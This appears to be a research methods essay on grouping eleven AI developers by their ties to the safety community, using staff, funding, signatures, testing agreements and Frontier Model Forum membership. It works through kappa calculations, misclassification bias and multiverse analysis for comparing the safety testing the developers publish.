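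When data are incomplete, it is safer to work out the lowest and highest plausible values and check whether both put the developer in the same group. Suppose a coder has traced half of a developer's technical staff and found two people from alignment organizations. If the other half contains between none and six, the total is between two and eight, so the developer falls short of the staff minimum of ten. If the range included ten and no other indicator determined the group, the coder should leave the developer unclassified.

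When an indicator doesn't apply to a developer, there is no missing value to estimate. One common solution is to average only the indicators that apply, but this can separate developers that the community influences equally. Suppose a listed company and a start-up both score 0.6 on staff, and neither has taken EA-linked money. The listed company couldn't realistically have taken any, so only its staff score counts and its average is 0.6. The start-up could have, so it scores 0 on funding and its average is 0.3. A cut-off of 0.5 puts them in different groups.

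The "any tie" rule avoids this problem because both developers pass the minimum on staff, so neither is classed as weakly tied. An ineligible indicator doesn't count for or against a developer. The rule is still unfair to developers with fewer eligible indicators, because they have fewer chances to show a tie. The researcher can limit this unfairness by requiring a usable staff count for every developer she calls weakly tied, and by comparing funding only among developers that could have received it.

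### A profile or a single number

A profile lists each developer's indicators without combining them, which keeps information that a single score loses. In the OECD's technology example, Finland and Japan have similar overall scores, 74 and 70, but Finland scores 19 for patents and 100 for university enrolment, while Japan scores 100 for patents and 36 for enrolment. Two developers with the same score for ties could differ as much if one employed many former alignment staff and the other depended on a single donor. A researcher studying how the community influenced them needs to see that difference.

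In slides for a statistics webinar, Mazziotta (2024) argues for reducing the number of dimensions because the human eye can't see more than three. He suggests either using fewer indicators or combining them into a composite index. The argument is strong for dozens of indicators and nearly 200 countries, but weaker for three indicators and eleven developers, which fit in a 33-cell table that takes a minute to read.

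But having so few developers is also the best argument against relying on profiles alone. Three yes-or-no indicators allow eight profiles, and five allow 32. Hardly any of the eleven developers might share a profile, which could easily leave no weakly tied group to compare with the others. Profiles also leave the researcher free to see which firms test and then decide that the indicator that happens to match is the important one.

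A researcher can get most of the benefits of both a single grouping rule and a full profile of indicators by stating the rule before she collects the data and publishing each developer's profile beside the result. Stating the rule in advance stops her from choosing an indicator afterwards because it gives the result she wants. With the full profiles, a reader who thinks money matters more than staff can regroup the developers and repeat the comparison.

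## Which developers count as weakly tied under each index

The table profiles all eleven developers. Staff and funding entries are as of 31 December 2024, the study's cutoff for ties, and signatures are from the list as of 4 October 2024. The last two columns give the date a tie began, or the latest date for which there is evidence that the developer lacked it.

| Developer | Staff from alignment organizations | EA-linked funding | Leaders who signed the 2023 statement | US testing agreement | Forum member |
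|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unknown | At most 1.4% of capital, or 7.7% with the stake FTX sold | 6 | 29 August 2024 | July 2023 |
| OpenAI | Unknown | $30 million grant in 2017, board seat since ended | 5 | 29 August 2024 | July 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Unknown | Ineligible | 4 | 5 May 2026 | July 2023, through Google |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Ineligible | 2 | 5 May 2026 | July 2023 |
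| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | 2 | Unannounced, by 20 January 2025; announced 5 May 2026 | No, February 2026 |
| Meta | Unknown | Ineligible | 0 | None, 24 June 2026 | 20 May 2024 |
| Amazon | Unknown | Ineligible | 0 | None announced, May 2026 | 20 May 2024 |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | 0 | None announced, May 2026 | No, February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Uninformative | 0 | Ineligible, May 2026 | Probably ineligible, February 2026 |
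| Alibaba | Unknown | Ineligible | 0 | Ineligible, May 2026 | Probably ineligible, February 2026 |
| Z.ai | Unknown | Uninformative | 0 | Ineligible, May 2026 | Probably ineligible, February 2026 |

Of the table's 55 cells, 26 have no usable value because they are unknown, ineligible or uninformative. These include the whole staff column, since there is no published count of former alignment staff for any of these firms.

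### The strongest and weakest rows

Anthropic and OpenAI have a tie in every column with data, though OpenAI's funding tie is old and its board seat has ended. Google DeepMind comes next. It could not have received EA-linked funding after Google bought it, and it signed its US testing agreement almost two years after the other two.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai each have only one observed value, a zero for signatures. They look weak on everything, but the other four cells in each row are not evidence of how close the firm is to the community. DeepSeek's zero is also doubtful, because Beijing reportedly restricted the company's contact with the media.

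The Future of Life Institute reports that DeepSeek's researchers and policy staff are engaging more with existential risk, and cites a speech in which the researcher Chen Deli was pessimistic about AI's effect on society. But Chen's quoted concern was that people would have no work to do, rather than extinction, so a coder who scores speeches as well as signatures should still give this speech a zero.

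Mistral is the best-documented case of a weakly tied developer because its row has three observed values, all negative. However, one of them records only that Mistral has no agreement with an American agency that has signed only with American firms and their subsidiaries.

### Six developers that can change group

**Meta** counts as weakly tied by leaders' signatures and by testing agreements, but not by Forum membership. It was still a member at the end of 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) listed Meta's director of AI policy and governance among the members' representatives. Meta could have one tie in a study of 2024 and three in a study of late 2026, because its chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 and a spokesperson told reporters a month earlier that Meta hoped to sign a testing agreement soon.

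Forum membership is the only recorded tie that keeps **Amazon** out of the weak group, and it may be weak evidence about Amazon as a developer. According to the Forum's 2025 report, members need the resources to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models, and Amazon's cloud business sells access to Anthropic's models as well as its own. If the Forum applied the same condition in May 2024, Amazon could have met it without training a leading model.

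**Microsoft's** classification depends on the index and the year. It passes a rule that requires one leader's signature on the 2023 statement, but fails a rule that requires the chief executive's. It had no US testing agreement until May 2026, so a researcher who relied on agreements alone would class it as weakly tied in 2024 and strongly tied two years later, though it had helped to found the Forum before 2024.

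**xAI** has the opposite pattern to Amazon, with two leaders' signatures and a testing agreement but no Forum membership. Both ties need checking, because the two co-founders who signed have reportedly left and xAI's first government agreement may date from just after the cutoff. Elon Musk's own opinions are better documented. The Future of Life Institute quotes his 2024 estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad".

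xAI's absence from the Forum is also hard to interpret. xAI was founded in 2023 and might not have had the safety track record that the Forum requires, or it might never have applied. Its absence could therefore reflect either its safety practice or its willingness to work with other developers.

**Google**'s classification depends mainly on whether the coder assesses Google DeepMind or Google as a whole. Google DeepMind passes even the chief-executive rule, which Google as a whole fails. The Future of Life Institute found the same division in interviews, where Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks and Google's leaders do not. The date also matters, since a study that used only testing agreements would count Google DeepMind as weakly tied for 2024. Google DeepMind's classification is otherwise fairly stable.

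**Z.ai** changes group if the study uses a later letter, the October 2025 superintelligence statement, because its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed it. The Future of Life Institute also reports that he and the firm's chief scientist, Tang Jie, have acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks. A staff count that included Chinese safety groups could move Z.ai too, and those ties, unlike the letter, might predate the cutoff.

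### Measuring agreement between two indicators

Forum membership and testing agreements are both formal commitments by a whole firm, so they might identify the same developers. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two coders agree beyond chance, can test this if each indicator is treated as a coder.

The calculation for the seven American developers in May 2026 is correct only if xAI was outside the Frontier Model Forum and neither Meta nor Amazon had a testing agreement. The Forum's membership page does not list xAI, and Engadget reported in June that Meta had not yet signed a testing agreement. NIST did not name Amazon in the May announcement, but Amazon's classification is provisional because it could have an unannounced agreement, as xAI once did.

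| May 2026 | Has a testing agreement | No known agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum member | 4: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | 2: Amazon, Meta | 6 |
| Not a member | 1: xAI | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The two indicators give the same answer for four of the seven developers, so observed agreement is 4/7, or 0.571. Chance agreement comes from the totals. Six of the seven are members and five have agreements, so two unrelated indicators would both give "yes" with probability 6/7 × 5/7 = 0.612. They would both give "no" with probability 1/7 × 2/7 = 0.041. Together these make 0.653, and then:

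κ = (0.571 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = −0.24

A negative kappa means that the indicators match less often than expected by chance. Here the result depends entirely on xAI, the only non-member, so it doesn't show that joining the Forum and working with government testers are rival strategies. With six members and five agreements among seven firms, kappa can only be −0.24, if the non-member has an agreement, or 0.59, if it does not. If the five agreements were assigned at random, kappa would be negative five times in seven.

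In September 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had announced agreements. The indicators then matched for three developers: those two, and xAI, which had neither tie on the public record. Observed agreement was 3/7, or 0.429. Chance agreement was 6/7 × 2/7 + 1/7 × 5/7 = 0.347, which gives:

κ = (0.429 − 0.347) / (1 − 0.347) = 0.13

Kappa is higher in 2024 than in 2026, even though fewer developers match, because it subtracts the matches expected by chance. In 2026 most developers have both ties, so many matches would be expected by chance. In 2024 there are only two agreements, and fewer chance matches to subtract.

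xAI's unannounced agreement causes a further problem at the study's cutoff. If xAI had signed by 31 December 2024, the indicators match for only two of the seven developers on that date and kappa is −0.30. If it signed in January 2025, kappa is still 0.13. The sign of the result therefore depends on a date that nobody has published.

Adding developers from other countries changes kappa again:

| Developers and date | Matches | Kappa |
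|---|---|---|
| Seven American, September 2024 | 3 of 7 | 0.13 |
| Seven American, December 2024, if xAI had signed | 2 of 7 | −0.30 |
| Seven American, May 2026 | 4 of 7 | −0.24 |
| The same seven and Mistral, May 2026 | 5 of 8 | 0.14 |
| The same seven and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, May 2026 | 7 of 10 | 0.40 |
| All eleven, May 2026 | 8 of 11 | 0.46 |

With the three Chinese developers included, six of the ten firms are members and five have agreements. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Observed agreement is 0.7, so kappa is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40. The indicators seem to agree moderately well in this larger sample, even though the data for the seven American firms are the same as before.

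The three extra matches are doubtful because they come from firms that could not have had an American testing agreement and probably could not have joined the Forum. Adding three firms that don't develop AI would raise kappa by exactly as much, since they would also have neither tie, and adding enough of them would make it approach 0.73. Mistral's extra match is slightly better evidence because the Forum's written criteria don't obviously exclude it, but its lack of an American agreement is also almost automatic.

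Even at face value, 0.40 is weak evidence with only ten developers. Assigning the five agreements among them at random would make the indicators match for at least seven developers about 26% of the time.

The right sample depends on the question. To learn whether the two indicators measure the same thing, the researcher should include only developers that could have had both ties, here the seven American firms. If she only wants to know whether switching indicators would change her groups, she can include every developer in her study, but she should describe the result as overlap between two lists. In either case she should name the firms that don't match (Amazon, Meta and xAI), because their names are more informative than the figure of −0.24.

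May 2026 is also the last date for which this calculation is reasonably safe. The National Security Agency has a leading role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, but in August its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The coder should enter "unknown" for participation after May unless a company or the government confirms it.

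Kappa could stay at or below zero even if more developers signed agreements. If Meta signed one, the indicators would match for five of the seven American developers, but kappa would still be negative, at −0.17. If Amazon signed as well, the indicators would match for six and kappa would be zero. Every firm would then have an agreement, so agreements could not help predict which firms belong to the Forum.

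The White House accord of September 2026 sorts the American firms differently again, and the shorter of the two reported lists of signatories now looks right. Wprost's *„Unites States”. Wpadka w porozumieniu Trumpa o superinteligencji* reports that President Trump posted a photograph of the page and that the heads of both firms were missing from the signatories. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), also counts six companies. With that list, kappa across the seven American firms is 0.30 between the accord and the May testing agreements, and −0.24 between the accord and Forum membership, so formal commitments are poor substitutes for one another even among large firms in one country.

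### Three indices, three weak groups

The five indicators can also form three separate indices. Under each rule below, a developer is weakly tied if it meets none of the conditions by 31 December 2024:

- People and money: it has at least ten staff from alignment organizations, or EA-linked funders supplied at least 10% of its capital.
- Public statements: at least one of its leaders signed the 2023 statement.
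- Agreements: it has a US testing agreement or belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

The people-and-money index cannot yet be used to classify any developer. No developer is known to meet the funding condition. Anthropic reaches at most 7.7%, even counting FTX's money, and $30 million is a tiny part of the billions OpenAI had raised by 2024. Classification therefore depends on staff counts, which are not available.

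Developers can be grouped provisionally using records of where newcomers to the field found jobs. The training programme MATS names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its alumni's employers, and all three have published a lot of safety research, so they are the most likely to have ten former alignment staff. The other eight go into the weak group for now, though MATS's list ends with unnamed "other employers", so a firm it doesn't name may still have hired alumni.

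| Index | Weakly tied developers |
|---|---|
| People and money, provisional | Microsoft, xAI, Meta, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai |
| Public statements | Meta, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai |
| Agreements | Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai; also xAI if it signed after the cutoff |
| All three | Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not weakly tied under any of the three indices. Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Amazon are weakly tied under some indices but not others. Google and Z.ai stay in the same group across the indices used here, and would change group only with a different unit, a later letter or a narrower rule about agreements.

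If xAI signed in time, the three weak groups are nested, with the group of four inside the group of six and the group of six inside the group of eight. Choosing an index then has the same effect as moving a cut-off up or down a single ranking. The nesting comes partly from how easy each condition is to meet. A large American firm, for example, could join the Forum without having anyone who worried about extinction. The nesting therefore does not by itself show that all the indicators measure one underlying closeness.

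A stricter agreements index that required both a testing agreement and Forum membership would have the largest weak group of the three indices instead of the smallest. At the end of 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI met both conditions, which would leave nine developers weakly tied. The three weak groups would still fit inside one another, but Google DeepMind would be weakly tied on agreements and not on the other two indices. By May 2026, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also met both conditions, while Meta and Amazon still lacked an agreement and xAI still lacked membership.

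The looser version has a different problem if xAI signed in time, because the agreements index then puts every American developer in one group and every foreign developer in the other. A researcher could get the same grouping from where the firms are headquartered.

Four developers are weakly tied on all three indices, but there is little evidence to support using them as a comparison group. Three are Chinese firms with one observed value each, included largely because nobody has counted their staff and they could not have formed the other ties. The fourth, Mistral, is the only one that might realistically have taken EA-linked money, and nobody has yet checked its investors for this study. It had raised only a few rounds by the end of 2024, so the check could take an afternoon.

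The coder should count staff at Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Amazon next. Signatures and formal agreements don't belong in the main measure for a study of influence on testing, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are very unlikely to have taken EA-linked money, so their result on that measure depends on whether the coder finds ten people. xAI's investors also need checking, but its staff count matters just as much. The weak group now has eight developers and would shrink to four if all four firms reached ten.

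## What a wrong grouping does to the comparison

If staff counts showed that Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Amazon each had ten people from alignment organizations, a study that had used the provisional groups would have misclassified four of the eight developers it counted as weakly tied. Such mistakes usually make the difference between the groups look too small if they are unrelated to how much the firms test, but they can make it look too large if they are related.

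### Errors unrelated to testing

Suppose that developers with truly strong ties publish tests in S of the four areas on average, and developers with truly weak ties in W. The true difference is S − W. The index makes some mistakes, so a share a of the group it labels "strong" is truly weak, and a share b of the group it labels "weak" is truly strong. If the misplaced firms test as much as other firms of their true type, the averages are:

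- "Strong" group: (1 − a)S + aW
- "Weak" group: (1 − b)W + bS

Subtracting one from the other gives:

observed difference = (1 − a − b) × (S − W)

The classic source for this shrinkage is Aigner's *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation* (1973). Farahat's *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives the result in the form used here.

Suppose a study sorts twelve developers by their ties to the safety community, six into a "strong" group and six into a "weak" group. Two in the "weak" group actually have strong ties, and one in the "strong" group actually has weak ties. Developers with strong ties test in three areas on average and those with weak ties test in one, so the true difference is two areas.

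| Group | Truly strong | Truly weak | Total areas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "strong" | 5 | 1 | 16 | 2.67 |
| Labelled "weak" | 2 | 4 | 10 | 1.67 |

With three of the twelve firms in the wrong group, the observed difference is one area, half the true difference. The formula gives the same fraction, since 1 − 1/6 − 2/6 = 1/2.

If the two shares add up to one, the difference disappears, as expected if the index assigned firms by coin toss. If the index did worse than a coin toss, the sign would reverse. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) therefore assumes that the two error rates add up to less than one when it concludes that unrelated errors shrink an estimate.

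One mislabelled firm distorts the comparison more in a small group, because a and b are shares of the groups as labelled. The provisional people-and-money index puts three developers in the strong group and eight in the weak group. One wrong firm among the three removes a third of the true difference, while one among the eight removes an eighth. Farahat gives an example in which a language model labelled job advertisements as remote or not. In one set, the model labelled 26 jobs as remote. Employers had listed 10 of those as not remote, so 38% of the "remote" group appeared to be wrong, even though employers had listed 3,502 jobs as not remote and the model had mislabelled only those 10. The employers' listings were unreliable, though. Across all the advertisements, 86% of the jobs that the model seemed to label wrongly as remote were remote according to their own text.

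A researcher who knows a and b, the shares of firms wrongly placed in each group, can divide the observed difference by 1 − a − b to get the true one. According to *Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor* (2019), Aigner also developed a correction that uses outside information on the error rates. A study of ties is unlikely to have such information, but the researcher may be able to justify an upper limit on the errors. If at most one firm in each group of six belongs in the other, the true difference is at most 1.5 times the observed one.

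The formula describes an average over many possible sets of mistakes, but a study has only one set. Suppose the seven truly strong developers in the example test in 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 areas, and the five truly weak ones in 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. There are 105 ways to misplace two of the seven and one of the five. Across these, the observed difference averages exactly one area but ranges from 0 to 2.67, and in three cases it exceeds the true difference of two. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a review of occupational health studies, cites a simulation that also produced some overestimates. A researcher who finds a difference therefore can't assume that the true difference is larger.

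### Errors that depend on testing

When an indicator has outcome overlap, its mistakes are related to testing. For example, developers that already test are more likely to sign a testing agreement than those that don't, whatever their ties. The index then tends to put weakly tied testers in the "strong" group and strongly tied non-testers in the "weak" group.

In this invented table, each of eight developers either tests or doesn't, and only those that test have signed an agreement:

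| Developer | True ties | Tests | Testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | Yes | Yes |
| B | Strong | Yes | Yes |
| C | Strong | Yes | Yes |
| D | Strong | No | No |
| E | Weak | Yes | Yes |
| F | Weak | No | No |
| G | Weak | No | No |
| H | Weak | No | No |

Three of the four strongly tied developers test and one of the four weakly tied ones does, so the true difference is 50 percentage points (75% − 25%). If agreements define the groups, A, B, C and E count as strongly tied. All four of them test and none of the others do, so the observed difference is 100 points, twice the true one.

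The index misplaced only D and E, one firm in each group of four. With unrelated errors, the formula would predict 50 × (1 − 1/4 − 1/4), or 25 points. Farahat gives an exact version that accounts for the other 75:

observed difference = (1 − a − b)(S − W) + k₁g₁ + k₂g₂

Here g₁ is how much more the correctly placed strong firms test than the misplaced strong firms, and g₂ is how much more the misplaced weak firms test than the correctly placed weak firms. Both are 100 points in the table, because A, B and C test and D doesn't, and E tests while F, G and H don't. The weights depend on how many firms are in the wrong group:

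- k₁ = (1 − a)m + b(1 − m), where m is the share of truly strong firms in the "weak" group
- k₂ = a(1 − f) + (1 − b)f, where f is the share of truly weak firms in the "strong" group

All four shares are 1/4, so each weight is 3/8 and each extra term adds 37.5 points. The total is 25 + 37.5 + 37.5 = 100. Dividing the observed difference by 1 − a − b would make the estimate worse here, giving an impossible 200 points.

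Errors that depend on the outcome can also hide a difference. In Farahat's data, the language model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those it missed paid more than those it caught. Together, its errors made the pay gap between remote and other jobs look nearly 40% too small. The same could happen with staff counts if the developers that test most tell their staff to say little about their jobs online. The coder would then miss ties at those developers, and g₁ would be negative. Adding more developers would not help, since the coder would make the same kind of mistake with them.

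Using the same documents to measure both ties and testing causes a related problem. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* warns that when people report both their exposure and their illness in one questionnaire, errors may not shrink the estimated effect. The same could happen if a coder looks for both former METR staff and test results in the report that a firm released with its model. A firm that publishes short reports would score low on both, even if it had strong ties and tested a lot. Staff profiles and grant records are better sources for ties because they don't depend on how much a firm writes about safety.

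A coder who knows the results can create such errors without intending to. In Farahat's study, the relationship between a job's salary and whether a person coded it as remote was about three times as steep when the person could see the salary as when it was hidden. Farahat calls this suggestive rather than conclusive, but hiding the testing results from whoever scores ties takes little effort.

### Leaving out one developer at a time

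Leaving one developer out of a group of six can change the share of developers that test by up to 17 percentage points, compared with at most 0.17 points in a group of 600. A study of eleven developers should therefore repeat its comparison eleven times, leaving out a different firm each time. If the cut-off is the median or the widest gap, the researcher also has to recalculate it for each repeat.

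The Future of Life Institute's record of published tests covers nine of the developers, and all nine can be grouped by their leaders' signatures on the 2023 statement. This grouping is only an illustration, because signatures don't belong in the main measure of ties. It labels Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI "strong", and Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai "weak".

| Developer left out | "Strong" average | "Weak" average | Difference in areas |
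|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 0.80 | 2.95 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind | 3.67 | 0.80 | 2.87 |
| xAI | 4.00 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Meta | 3.75 | 0.00 | 3.75 |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai | 3.75 | 1.00 | 2.75 |

When one developer is left out at a time, removing Meta changes the difference most, but the difference never falls below 2.75 areas. This check makes the result look more stable than it is, because three of the weak developers are Chinese and may have published nothing for the same reason, and removing one of them leaves two others with the same result. Without all three, the weak group consists of Meta, with four areas, and Mistral, with none. Its average rises to 2 and the difference falls to 1.75. That difference depends on Mistral alone, since it would be slightly negative if Mistral had published tests in all four areas. The researcher should therefore also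 repeat the comparison without each set of developers that share a country, an owner or a legal regime.

As a separate check from removing firms, the researcher should move any developer whose classification is in doubt, such as one close to the cut-off, to the other group. Moving Meta to the "strong" group gives a difference of 3.80. A firm can strongly affect the result without being misclassified, so she shouldn't drop Meta permanently just because the result would be neater without it.

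### Running every defensible index

Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, propose a broader check called multiverse analysis. The researcher lists every reasonable option for each choice in preparing the data, runs the analysis for every combination, and reports all the results. They say this extends the common practice of checking a result with and without outliers.

A multiverse analysis repeats a study's analysis for each reasonable combination of choices about preparing the data. Steegen et al. tried this on a study of whether fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships. The original analysis had found a statistically significant effect in the first sample of 275 women. Five choices about preparing those data, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, gave 180 combinations, 120 of them internally consistent. Only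 7 of the 120 produced a significant effect. In a second sample, 88 of 210 combinations did, and the result depended heavily on whether women who had answered "dating or involved with only one partner" were classified as single or in a relationship. Steegen et al. suggested rewording that question. In a study of ties, a multiverse analysis could similarly show whether the result depends on when xAI signed its first testing agreement, and so whether that date is worth finding out.

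Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, offer a similar method with a more informative graph. They sort the results from smallest to largest and plot them as a curve, with marks under each point to show which choices produced it. To test a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, they ran 1,728 versions of the analysis. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most were in the same direction as the original study's, but only 37 were statistically significant.

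They also test the whole curve at once by shuffling the hurricanes' names many times and checking how often chance produces a similar set of results. A researcher could shuffle the testing results among developers in the same way, but developers' ties aren't assigned more or less at random the way hurricanes' names are. The shuffling would treat DeepSeek and Anthropic as interchangeable apart from their ties, so the curve is more useful here as a display than as a test.

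The eleven developers can be grouped in 60 ways (5 × 2 × 2 × 3), using five indicators, two dates, two definitions of the firm (Google or Google DeepMind) and three cut-offs. Some of these are duplicates because one indicator is membership of the Frontier Model Forum. A developer is either a member or not, so the cut-off makes no difference, and Google DeepMind inherits Google's membership, so the definition of the firm makes no difference either. The twelve Forum groupings therefore reduce to two, one for each date, which leaves 50 in all.

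Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that such an analysis can hide a good answer among bad ones. If a study makes five two-way choices and one option is clearly better each time, only one of the 32 combinations, or 3%, is fully justified. They simulated a study of inflammation and depression with a true effect of 0.20. Across 1,216 versions of the analysis, the median estimate was 0.01, which looks like no effect. They could justify only two sets of six versions, which they kept separate because each set assumed different causes and effects.

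Simonsohn and colleagues had already set a rule in 2015 that guards against this: a specification curve should leave out versions the researcher considers invalid or redundant. For a study of influence on testing, that rule removes most of the 60 groupings:

| Reason for removing groupings | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements and Forum membership overlap with testing | 24 | 36 |
| Signatures measure shared belief, not exposure or dependence | 12 | 24 |
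| The later date falls after the tests | 12 | 12 |

Of the remaining twelve versions, six use staff counts and six use funding. The funding versions need a separate graph because they can compare only the four developers that could have taken EA-linked money. Keeping the invalid versions could also exaggerate this study's result, because groupings based on testing agreements may produce a large difference even if ties had no effect.

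The rule does not settle who decides which versions are defensible. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same data about teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One concluded that any association was small. The other made different choices and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. A researcher could also exclude whatever spoils her result and find a reason afterwards. She can reduce this risk by writing down her reasons before the analysis and publishing the excluded results in an appendix, where readers who disagree can use them.

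Even with a good list, if 9 of the 12 groupings show a difference, that doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that it is real. The groupings reuse the same firms and often differ only in where they put one of them, so nine results may contain little more evidence than one. Rohrer and colleagues discuss a more cautious reading, in which any result from a justified version of the analysis remains possible, even if only one version produces it.

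### What a study should report

Fixing an index in advance doesn't show whether other reasonable groupings would give the same result, so Simonsohn and colleagues suggest committing in advance to the whole set of versions of the index. Much of the testing record up to June 2026 is already public, so a researcher who has read it can't choose an index for it without knowing the results. She can still fix one now and apply it to models that developers release later.

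The study should report:

- The main index and every alternative, with a dated public copy from before anyone on the team examined the outcomes they will use.
- Each developer's value on each indicator, with sources, and with "unknown" and "not eligible" marked separately from zero.
- Who scored the ties, and whether they had seen the testing results.
- The average and number of developers in each group, as well as the difference between the groups.
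- How many developers in each group could plausibly be in the wrong one, and whether those mistakes could be related to testing.
- The smallest and largest differences after leaving out one developer at a time, and after leaving out related sets, with the names of the firms responsible.
- The result for every defensible grouping, and the reason for excluding each of the others.
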